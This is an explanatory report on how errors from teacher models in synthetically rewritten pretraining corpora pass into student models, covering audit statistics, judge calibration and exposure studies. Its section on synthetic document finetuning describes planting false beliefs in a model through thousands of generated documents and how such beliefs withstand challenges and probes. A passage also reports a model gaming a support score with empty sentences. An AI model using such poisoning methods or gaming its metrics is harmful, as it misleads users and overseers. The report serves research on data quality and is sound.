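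Liu and colleagues found a case where the two measurements disagree. They compared human summaries with those of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents. For four collections, the prompt forbade information missing from the source. For the fifth, in which scientific papers are turned into news, it invited explanations of technical terms. When the checking programs could look only at the source, the human summaries in the fifth collection scored below the models' average. When the programs could also search the web, the human summaries came out ahead. Apparently, much of what the human writers had added was true background that the source-only check had counted as error.

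In their main test, Liu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if either the source or the web supported it. That works for comparing summarisers, but it would count the bridge's wrong length as supported. Someone auditing a corpus should record support from the source and support from the web separately.

### Published error rates

Yang and colleagues checked the factuality of text produced by synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, the method that turned a post about San Diego coffeehouses into a new article. They had a model judge sort 10,000 documents from each of three corpora. One corpus was real web text, and the other two were synthetic, written by models trained on 10 billion and 50 billion tokens of real text respectively.

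| Corpus | Factual error | No factual error | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real documents | 1.81% | 66.74% | 31.44% |
| Smaller synthetic corpus | 15.09% | 50.47% | 34.43% |
| Larger synthetic corpus | 8.65% | 59.43% | 31.91% |

The last column holds opinion pieces, private diaries and texts about people or things too obscure to check. Yang and colleagues describe errors including false claims about football transfers and wrong company locations in a text about eco-labels.

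The judge never saw the seed documents, so the table measures whether the new texts are true, not how much the writer model added. It still allows a rough inference about additions, because the seeds were drawn at random from the real corpus, where the judge found errors in only 1.81% of documents. Even if all those errors had passed into the new texts, they would explain less than 2 of the 15 percentage points in the smaller corpus. The writer model must have added most of the rest.

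These rates are per document, so a text with one wrong date among thirty claims counts the same as a text that is wrong throughout. The rates are also lower because they include the third of documents that the judge could not classify. Among the rest, the error rates were 2.6% for real text, 23.0% for the smaller synthetic corpus and 12.7% for the larger. A 3-billion-parameter model with no training in following instructions wrote the synthetic text, and a large prompted teacher may well make fewer errors.

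The problem did not show up in benchmark scores. In the smaller experiment, a student trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text scored 25.9% on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, while a student trained on the same number of tokens of real text alone scored 22.5%.

Answering questions from retrieved passages resembles rewriting, because the model is given a text and should stay within it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They classed a sentence as copied if at least half its words lay in runs of five or more words taken verbatim from the passages, and treated the rest as the models' own. Between 3.6% and 32.6% of the models' own sentences were unsupported by the passages, compared with 1.1% to 9.6% of copied ones. Depending on the model and the set of questions, the models' own sentences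 were unsupported 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones.

Part of this gap could come from the checker, since automatic checkers tend to accept any sentence that overlaps with the source. But the gap also appears in human labels on 131,087 sentences from an existing collection of answers, where 12.2% of composed sentences and 1.9% of copied ones contained errors. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most. Rephrasing prompts instruct the teacher to use new wording, so a rewritten corpus will consist mostly of composed sentences, which makes the higher error rates more relevant.

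Much larger models also make unsupported claims. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the five models' summaries scored on average 0.04 to 0.13 lower than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 4 to 13 fewer supported claims per hundred. Even on the four collections where the prompt forbade additions, the models' summaries scored lower than the human ones in the source-only check.

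### Showing the judge the original text

All of these figures depend on the judge. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, tested whether a judge does better when it can see the original text. They had a model write a continuation from the first part of each of 200 web passages. Three judge models then labelled each continuation as containing no hallucination, a possible one or a definite one, in some runs with the original continuation for comparison and in others without it.

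Tan and colleagues report that the judges did better when given the original text, but their figures only partly support this. After inspecting the results by hand, they used the labels of one judge, GPT-4o, as the standard for the other two. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with GPT-4o 55% of the time on average with the original text, up from 37% without it. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreement rose only from 72% to 73%. GPT-4o can also be wrong, so agreement with it is not the same as accuracy.

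I find the judges' verdicts on the original texts more persuasive.

When given nothing to compare the original continuations against, GPT-OSS-120B labelled between 21% and 53% of them as definite hallucinations, depending on how the prompt defined the term. GPT-4o's figures ranged from 1.5% to 39.5%. Under one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B flagged 21% of the texts, GPT-4o flagged 2% and the Llama model flagged none. Web pages do contain errors, but the models judged the same 200 texts, so the differences under that prompt come from the judges rather than the texts.

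A developer can use the same method as a control by first running the judge on a few hundred source documents that people have checked and counting how many it rejects. When auditing the rewrites, the developer should give the judge the source and ask about support and truth in separate questions. The prompt that Tan and colleagues adopted combined the two by accepting a statement if the original supported it or if it was general knowledge. Giving the judge the source won't help with step 4 if the judge makes the same factual mistakes as the teacher.

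False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Pham and colleagues measured their best judge against human labels and got a balanced accuracy of 0.81, which is the average of the share of bad sentences it caught and the share of good sentences it passed. Suppose that both shares are 81% and that 8% of the claims in a sample are really false. The judge will flag 81% of the false claims and 19% of the true ones, which adds up to 24% of the sample, three times the real rate. If the developer knows both shares from a set of human-labelled claims, the error is easy to undo:

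real rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.24 − 0.19) / (0.81 − 0.19), or about 8%. Without human labels, the developer can't tell whether the 24% comes from a bad corpus or from a judge that flags too many sentences. Pham and colleagues ran three checkers on the same sentences written by Qwen3.5-9B, and the share judged unsupported was 10.7%, 23.9% or 29.2%, depending on the checker.

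### From a thousand claims to a whole corpus

Suppose a developer has sampled 1,000 added claims and careful checking shows that 80 are false. The estimated rate p is 8%. With n claims in the sample, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is 0.0086, so the interval runs from about 6.3% to 9.7%. If the teacher added an average of two claims per document, a corpus of 100 million documents contains 200 million added claims, about 16 million of them false. The interval for the number of false claims is 12.6 to 19.4 million, or somewhat wider in practice, because two claims per document is also an estimate.

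Even if none of the 1,000 sampled claims had been false, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean up to 600,000 false claims in the corpus. This uses a standard rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at 3/n when a sample of n claims contains no errors.

The formula also assumes that the claims are independent draws. Claims from one document usually aren't, because a teacher that has confused two bridges will get the engineer, the length and the cost wrong together. The previous section's correction for dependent sources applies here too. If the 1,000 claims come from 50 documents, with 20 from each and a correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same document, they count as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149 independent claims. The interval widens to roughly 4% to 12%. Taking a few claims from each of many documents gives a narrower interval for the same number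 of claims.

### Counting distinct false claims

Sixteen million false claims could be 16 million different errors that appear once each, or 160,000 errors that appear in a hundred texts each. Only in the second case would the errors look well supported. The sample is too small to distinguish the two cases, because even in the second there is only about a 2% chance that the 80 false claims in the sample would include the same error twice.

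The developer therefore has to search the whole corpus for each false claim from the sample. It helps to first put the claim in a standard form of subject, property and value, such as "Marrowick Bridge, designer, Edwin Carrow". The developer can then search for the subject, and a person or a model reads the texts found and counts the number, m, that make the claim in any wording.

A claim that appears in a hundred texts is a hundred times as likely to enter the sample as a claim that appears in one. To correct for this, each sampled claim counts as only 1/m of a distinct claim:

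distinct false claims = total false claims × average of 1/m over the sample

Here are some invented search results for the 80 false claims:

| Texts containing the claim (m) | False claims in the sample | Estimated appearances in the corpus | Estimated distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8 million | 8 million |
| 10 | 30 | 6 million | 600,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 million | 20,000 |
| Total | 80 | 16 million | 8.62 million |

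The 20,000 claims that appear in a hundred texts each make up about 0.2% of the distinct errors but an eighth of all appearances, so a developer worried about laundering should start with them. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only ten sampled claims. If the search misses some rewordings, m will be too small and the errors will look more scattered than they are.

Recording how many source documents the m texts came from also helps to show whether the teacher made a single guess and copied it or tends to give the same wrong answer.

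### How the figures go wrong

Splitting a text into claims badly can change its measured error rate. If an article makes five claims and one is false, the rate is 20%. A program that also extracts five trivial true claims, such as "There is a bridge", will report 10%. Trivial claims are common. Pham and colleagues looked for sentences that a checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. On average, these made up 20% to 28% of the supported sentences that their four models wrote. When they trained one of the models to maximise its share of supported sentences, it came to write sentences like "A film was made", and its score reached 99.8%. A developer who picks a rewriting prompt for its high support rate could end up choosing one that produces similarly uninformative sentences.

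Splitting can also create errors. If the teacher wrote that Carrow may have designed the bridge and the program extracts "Carrow designed the bridge", the audit will record the added certainty as the teacher's error.

The measured false rate also depends on how the developer counts claims that nobody can check. Suppose that of 100 added claims, outside evidence confirms 60, contradicts 10 and neither confirms nor contradicts 30. The false rate is 10% if the developer divides by all 100 claims and 14% if the 30 are left out. If all 30 are false, the true rate is 40%. The programs that Liu and colleagues used handle such claims differently. FActScore divides by every claim it extracts, SAFE leaves out those for which its searches found nothing relevant, and VeriScore removes opinions and hypothetical statements before it starts checking. Leaving out opinions does little harm, but leaving out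 obscure facts can hide the errors that the audit is meant to find, because an invented detail about a little-known subject often has nothing online to contradict it. If no website names the real designer of the Marrowick Bridge, the false claim that Carrow designed it will be one of the 30. The safest course is to publish the numbers of confirmed, contradicted and unresolved claims.

Obscure subjects are also easy to undersample. A teacher probably makes more mistakes about them because its training data contained less text about them. Suppose that 5% of added claims concern obscure subjects, and that 40% of those claims are false, compared with 4% of the rest. The overall error rate would be 5.8%, which doesn't reveal the much higher rate for obscure subjects. A simple random sample of 1,000 claims would include only about 50 about obscure subjects, and the 95% confidence interval for their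 error rate would run from about 26% to 54%.

The developer can fix this by sampling the two groups separately. This means sorting subjects by how often the original corpus mentions them, then drawing 500 claims from the rare group and 500 from the rest. This narrows the rare group's interval to about 36% to 44%. To get the overall rate, the developer multiplies each group's rate by its share of the corpus, 5% and 95%, and adds the two. A plain average of the 1,000 claims would give 22%, which is too high because the rare group makes up half the sample but only 5% of the corpus.

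## When repeated and varied wording makes a student hold a false claim

A search of the corpus can show that twenty-one texts name Edwin Carrow as the designer of the Marrowick Bridge, but not whether a student trained on them will name him too. That depends on how often the claim appears, how many ways it is worded, and what the other texts about the bridge say.

### What the training objective counts

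The pretraining objective counts every document separately, regardless of who wrote it or what text it was derived from. If a document mentions a source, the student only has a few more words to predict.

Suppose that 21 texts complete the phrase "The bridge was designed by" with Carrow's name and 3 complete it with the real designer's. If the student gives Carrow probability q and the real designer 1 − q, these texts contribute

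21 log q + 3 log(1 − q)

to the sum that training tries to maximise. The maximum is at q = 21/24, or 0.875, which is simply Carrow's share of the texts. A careful reader who knew that the 21 texts came from one guess and the other 3 from separate researchers would side with the 3. But the formula has no term for the number of origins.

The shares also depend on whether the errors agree. *Truth as a Compression Artifact* covers a case where the correct answer has half the probability and N wrong answers split the rest.

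*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) shows how a common measure of accuracy can mislead. If half the texts gave the right name and the rest were split evenly among ten wrong names, each wrong name would get 5%, far below the right name's 50%. If all the erroneous texts gave the same wrong name, it would tie with the right one.

Real students only approximate these shares. The calculation also assumes that all 24 texts use the same phrase, but rewritten texts vary in wording. A student that produces a name after one phrase may fail to produce it after another.

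### Reciting a fact and using it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each six attributes, including a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of everyone. They then finetuned the models (trained them further) on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

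| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The models trained on single biographies could complete those biographies almost perfectly, but they couldn't answer questions about them. A larger model still couldn't answer the questions after seeing each biography 1,350 times.

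To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that read information from the numbers inside a model.

When the model had trained on a single biography of each person, a probe could identify a person's employer only 2% of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer's name. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences as a whole instead of to the person. When it had trained on five shuffled versions, a probe could read all six attributes with almost perfect accuracy soon after the person's name. By the same mechanism, a model trained on twenty-one identical copies of an article might tie Carrow's name to the surrounding sentences, while one trained on twenty-one rewordings would tie it to the bridge.

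Allen-Zhu and Li advised developers to rewrite rare but important data before pretraining, and said a small model would be good enough because it doesn't need to know the facts itself. That is reasonable if the model only restates them. But they had a Llama model write the biographies for a more realistic version of their dataset. Their sample describes its invented subject as a renowned strategist who loves travelling, and neither detail is among her six attributes. They discarded biographies that left out an attribute and asked questions only about the six, so additions like these couldn't affect the scores.

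The gap between reciting and using a fact also appears in pretrained models. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. If asked whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen, a model that can use this fact will answer that the container would melt, while a model that can only recite it will just repeat the fact.

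After training on a fact in two fixed formats, the models gave many answers that stated the fact but failed to draw the right conclusion. The share of answers containing the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. With 24 varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Extending the repetitive training to 192 steps did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact. The varied examples included worked consequences, but these weren't essential, since 24 varied restatements and recall questions alone cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4.

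Varied wording of some facts can also help a model recall other facts that it has seen in only one format. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained one model on invented capital cities in five formats, such as questions and commands, and another on the same capitals only as plain statements. Both models then learned a new set of capitals, all as plain statements. When asked for the new capitals in a list format that was new to both models, the first answered correctly 97.7% of the time and the second never did. Practice with wrong capitals also helped, but less.

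A large student gets plenty of such practice from ordinary web text, so it may be able to use a false claim it has seen in only one wording. A developer can't count on preventing this by removing reworded duplicates. But the transfer has limits. When the prompt used a possessive ("X's capital is"), practice raised accuracy only from 4% to 17%.

### Paraphrases and auxiliary views

A paraphrase changes a text's words but keeps its content. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, compared paraphrases of a document with what they call auxiliary views (textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages about the same document). They chose 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports absent from the training data of OLMo-2, a family of open models. They then continued training the models on different versions of these documents,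 keeping the total number of tokens equal.

In the test closest to real pretraining, they used a 7-billion-parameter model and batches of 1,024 sequences. These are its scores on multiple-choice questions:

| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Inferences from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
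| The same plus auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing did not consistently help more than repeating the original. The auxiliary views helped modestly, but a student trained only on them was worse at completing statements with the exact words of the original.

With smaller batches, paraphrasing did help models of 7 billion parameters and above. In one such run, repeating the original text improved the student's inferences for about 20 exposures, then made them sharply worse as the student overfitted, meaning it learned the particular text too closely. Paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures. Large batches contain more unrelated text, which also seems to prevent overfitting, so paraphrasing helps less. Lee and colleagues think this explains why Allen-Zhu and Li, who used batches of 96, found such a large benefit from paraphrasing,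 while another team, using batches of 2,048, found that it did harm.

Auxiliary views leave the teacher more room for error than paraphrases do. The paraphrasing prompt for medical reports required the teacher to preserve diagnoses, doses, laboratory values and outcomes. For the auxiliary views, one model wrote an outline or a list of questions and another wrote the text, with instructions to restate, explain or reorganise the document's content for students or a wider audience. An explanation usually needs a reason, a comparison or an example, and if the document doesn't supply one, the teacher has to. The views totalled nearly eight times the length of the originals but contained only 33% of the phrases needed to answer the factual questions, compared with 60% for the paraphrases.

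The scores don't measure how many of the additions were false, because every question was about the original document. A textbook chapter could misstate the history of a drug without lowering the student's score. Across eleven teacher configurations, the student's factual score stayed between 38.5% and 40.5% and didn't rise with the teacher's knowledge of the subject. The least knowledgeable teacher, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, produced the best student, so a developer who picks a teacher by this measure has no reason to avoid a less knowledgeable one.

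Even so, giving a teacher more freedom to add material doesn't always make rewriting more useful. Lee and colleagues also had a teacher write chapters on the background needed to understand each document, leaving out the document's own findings, so the teacher added almost everything in them. For the same number of tokens, these chapters did not consistently beat paraphrases.

There is also a method that works well while adding very little. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Instruct*, invented 23 companies and tested how well an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned about them from different kinds of text:

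| Training text | Score on questions about the companies |
|---|---|
| Original documents | 4.2 |
| 100 rephrasings of each document | 17.7 |
| Text about pairs and triplets of entities, as in EntiGraph | 53.5 |
| Extracted facts, paraphrased and turned into instructions and answers | 81.8 |

In the best-scoring method, a teacher extracts individual facts from a document, removes duplicates and paraphrases each one. The questions come from fixed templates, such as "Tell me a fact about [company]." The teacher can still misread the document, but no step asks it to add information. Part of the advantage may come from the format, since the training examples resemble the test questions more closely than articles do. The result still shows that a developer can get most of the benefit of rewriting without asking the teacher to elaborate.

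### Forty thousand documents about one false fact

All these experiments concern how well students learn what a developer wants them to learn. Synthetic document finetuning plants a falsehood on purpose, by training a model on many generated documents that all take a chosen claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

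| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies |
| An event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf league |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| A blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

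For each fact, Slocum's team began with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model listed suitable types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and proposed ideas for each type. It then wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned the model under test on the mixture for one pass.

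They then tested for "belief depth", which has three parts. One part, generality, is whether the model uses a planted claim in tasks that don't ask about it. After planting the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F), they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the true or the false version, and they excluded ambiguous responses. The finetuned model used most of the planted claims in such tasks, but used the blatantly false ones less consistently.

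A planted claim is robust if it survives a challenge. Warning the model that it had just been trained on something false, and telling it to reason from first principles, only slightly reduced its agreement with the planted facts. The model also held to most of them through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. In a separate test, letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering had almost no effect. Blatant errors were more fragile. For example, the model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

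The third part used probes to examine the model's internal representations. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test, probes trained specifically to separate planted falsehoods from true statements detected most of the planted claims, but missed all the ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried two other methods, putting the false facts in the model's prompt and editing its parameters directly. The model often abandoned the prompted claims when challenged, and the edited ones rarely carried over to other tasks.

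In runs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, the false belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. With the total fixed at 40,000, using more distinct prompts to generate the documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but greatly improved its use of the claim in wider reasoning. For the more plausible facts, a smaller set of documents repeated over several passes worked about as well as 40,000 different ones.

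Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent credibility of the sources by rewriting the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the results were about the same. Clear statements of the claim and consistency between documents mattered much more than realism. This is a problem for rewritten corpora, because texts from one teacher are likely to agree with each other even when they read like machine output.

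The model also tended to hold a false answer more firmly after training if it had given that answer more probability beforehand. A teacher's inventions are, almost by definition, statements to which a language model assigns high probability. If the student assigns similar probabilities, many of these inventions will resemble the easily planted events more than the inverse cube law.

The damage can extend beyond the planted claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each false fact, using 10,000 documents per fact. These models lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, though their scores on three general benchmarks barely changed.

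### From thousands of documents to twenty

Most differences between a rewriting pipeline and these experiments make a false claim harder to learn in the pipeline. Half of the documents in the finetuning runs concerned a single claim, but twenty documents of the same length would make up only one part in 100 million of a trillion-token corpus. The finetuning documents were also written to reinforce the claim, whereas a teacher may mention Carrow once in an article about something else.

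Experiments that vary the number of exposures during pretraining are a better guide. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, scattered biographies of 20,000 invented people through educational web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times in a corpus of a billion tokens. Their small models rarely learned facts they saw eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. The test was easy, since it asked the models to complete a sentence in one of the five wordings used in training.

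Twenty-one texts about the Marrowick Bridge would fall within that range, but a real corpus is far larger. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages up to 256 times into corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens, then pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on them. The models memorised a passage better when the same number of copies were in the smaller corpus. If relative frequency were all that mattered, twenty exposures in a billion tokens would equal 20,000 in a trillion. That probably underestimates what students can learn, because larger models tend to learn from fewer exposures and the comparison covers only two corpus sizes. Repeated passes over the corpus also increase the number of exposures, so twenty-one texts give 84 exposures after four passes.

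There is no safe number of exposures to a false claim. In *Rewriting History* (2025), adding documents relevant to a fact made models more likely to learn it but didn't guarantee it, and removing such documents didn't always prevent them from learning it. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models recall frequent facts better, and that they continue to learn and forget facts throughout pretraining. Wei and colleagues also found that models can forget a passage if they stop encountering it. Shuffling the corpus spreads the copies of a false claim over the whole training run, which helps the student retain it.

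These studies don't include true text that contradicts the inserted facts. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) included such text in *Layer of Truth*, where they continued training Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of true and false statements about 52 facts, many of them well known, such as the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they preferred it 27% to 33% of the time, so their earlier knowledge still gave the true answer an advantage. At 90% or more, they preferred the false answer more than 55% of the time. The models' preferences often stayed stable for a long time and then switched suddenly, so a student that passes a test halfway through training may fail it later.

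Every text that names a designer for the Marrowick Bridge names Carrow, and the student has no earlier knowledge that contradicts this. If the bridge were famous, true texts would vastly outnumber the teacher's mistakes. The danger is therefore greatest for obscure subjects, which the teacher is also more likely to get wrong. However, obscure subjects have few source documents, so a pipeline that rewrites each page only a few times will usually produce too few copies of the error for the student to learn it.

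### Learning a claim and holding it firmly

A student that has learned a false claim may still lose it in later training, and varied wording of the claim doesn't seem to prevent this. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and then tested it on the first. They varied separately how they had presented the first fact and the later ones:

| Wording of the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
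|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The percentages show how often the model correctly answered questions about the first fact. The wording of the later facts strongly affected these results, while the wording of the first fact had no clear effect. Some claims also remain more probable than before training, even after the model stops giving them as answers. A related experiment used twenty facts. When the model failed every question about a fact it had learned through repetition, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training.

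Models taught a false claim through thousands of documents do hold to it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether they were sure, then told them that authoritative sources disagreed. The models finetuned on documents kept to the false claim more often than models given it in a prompt. But this comparison can't show whether the variety of the documents made the difference. Slocum and colleagues, who did vary the documents, found that the main benefit of variety was in wider reasoning.

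The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the second part of the laundering thesis. Varied repetition can make a student use a false claim under more phrasings and in more kinds of task. The claim's resistance to contradiction seems to depend more on the number of documents, the plausibility of the claim and what the student learns afterwards. Even the number of exposures may not always matter. In a continual-learning experiment described in a later section, the share of lies absorbed was nearly the same after one exposure as after many.

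The risk is greatest when a developer expands a small specialist collection several hundredfold and trains an existing student model on the result, because the same error could appear hundreds of times in a short training run, with little or no text to contradict it.

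## Which teacher errors pass to the student and which cancel out

A student doesn't copy every mistake its teacher makes. Whether mistakes pass to the student depends mostly on whether the wrong answers agree with one another. If they differ, they can cancel out, and the student can end up more accurate than the texts it learned from.

### How a student can beat its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the moves and results of online chess games, without giving them the rules. They capped player ratings in the training games at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from.

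They did so only at a low temperature, the setting that controls how a model chooses among possible next tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token as often as its probability suggests. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% make a dozen different mistakes, about 5% each. A model that has learned these frequencies will make a mistake 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, but near 0 it will almost always play the best move, because that is the players' most common choice. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that reproduces the average of its experts can't beat the best of them unless the temperature is lowered.

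The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves and think this is why, since a vote can't remove a mistake that most voters make. They stress that they have shown only the removal of errors, not the discovery of ideas that no expert had.

The follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), took a large network of facts, replaced the names with invented ones, and simulated experts who each held a fixed set of right and wrong beliefs. Each wrong belief replaced the correct name with a random one of the same type, such as one country with another. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the trained model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

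For a typical fact, about 20 of those experts are right and 80 are wrong. If the 80 wrong answers are spread over 40 names, each wrong name gets about two votes and the right one wins easily. If all 80 share one misconception, the wrong name wins 80 to 20. More paragraphs from the same experts wouldn't change either result, because each expert would give the same answer again.

Abreu and colleagues accept that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. A student can still do well if people who know the subject write about it more than people who don't know it. In another experiment, each simulated expert knew only 10% or even 1% of the facts but wrote mainly about those. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate. The human-written web is a little like this, since someone who writes about the Marrowick Bridge has probably taken an interest in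 it. A teacher model writes about whatever page the pipeline sends it, so rewriting probably weakens the link between knowing a subject and writing about it.

Labels could restore some of that link. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) reports on models trained on a mixture of expert and non-expert demonstrations. Without labels, the models' success rate rose only in proportion to the share of expert demonstrations, and when that share was 0.5%, they almost never succeeded. With labels and a cue for expert behaviour, they succeeded 30% of the time at the same share. Without the cue, the labelled data didn't help.

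For the Marrowick Bridge, even scattered guesses may not cancel out. Suppose the teacher writes twenty articles and makes a new guess at the designer in each, naming Edwin Carrow four times and sixteen other people once each. If three older texts name the real designer, Carrow's name appears more often, four times to three, although the student should give neither name a probability above about 17%. If no text names the real designer, the most common name will be wrong.

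### The part of a teacher's error that more text can't remove

One teacher's mistakes are partly random and partly fixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two by asking small models the same estimation questions repeatedly. A model's answers to a question scattered almost independently around their average, so averaging many of them removed the scatter. But the average itself was off by an amount that no number of repeats could reduce. (Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, which limits the benefit of using several teachers.)

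In a simple statistical model, the effect on a student has an exact formula. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) derives it for a student that fits a linear equation to a teacher's numerical answers:

student's expected squared error = B + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

Here B is the teacher's squared systematic error, τ² is the variance of its random noise, d is the number of quantities the student has to estimate, and n is the number of examples. If d = 10, τ² = 1 and B = 0.05, the student's error with 111 examples is 0.05 from the systematic error plus 0.10 from the noise, or 0.15. With 1,011 examples, it is 0.05 + 0.01, or 0.06. More examples can bring the student's error closer to 0.05 but never below it.

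The same formula shows when a teacher helps. If real data have twice as much noise as the teacher's answers but no systematic error, the student learns better from the teacher up to 211 examples and better from real data after that. Language models are far more complicated, but the formula illustrates why a teacher can help when data are scarce and still limit what a student learns from a very large amount of the teacher's text.

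A student can also overcome its teacher's errors by using what it already knows. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves for a simple model that a student can combine easy features learned from a weak teacher with harder ones from its own broader pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found that when data were plentiful, a stronger student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but training too long could undo some of the gain. Neither mechanism seems likely to help with the Marrowick Bridge, because the student knows nothing else from which it could work out who designed it.

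### Random and coherent errors in training

In the chess and knowledge-network experiments, right answers won because the wrong answers varied, so each had less support. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested whether training favours right answers even without that advantage. He trained models from scratch on worked solutions to 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some corpora and coherent in others, meaning that one false rule applied to every problem of a given type.

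The main measure compares the right answer with every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers)

Each problem appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%. The more common measure, pairwise accuracy, is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to one particular wrong answer.

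| Model size (parameters) | Share, random errors | Pairwise accuracy, random errors | Share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Pairwise accuracy looks impressive for random errors because the possible wrong answers, an average of twelve per problem, split their half of the probability, as the ten wrong names did in the previous section. At 86 million parameters, pairwise accuracy was 37 points above chance, while the share was only 9 points above.

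The smaller models gave some of their probability to answers that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't show that they preferred random errors. On a related set of problems with no errors in the corpus, the smallest model gave the right answers only 64% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the largest. The coherent results fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%.

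The largest model had a modest preference for right answers over random errors, but no model in this comparison preferred right answers over coherent errors. The model preferred the coherent error in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it made up 80%. Random errors did less damage. With four of them for every correct solution, the right answer had a 36% share, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would predict.

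Krestnikov reports one exception, from a separate experiment in which a false rule changed the result of the first multiplication by a fixed amount and left the rest of the working correct. The right answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, even though the error was perfectly consistent. He has no measured explanation, so it remains unclear which coherent errors a model will resist.

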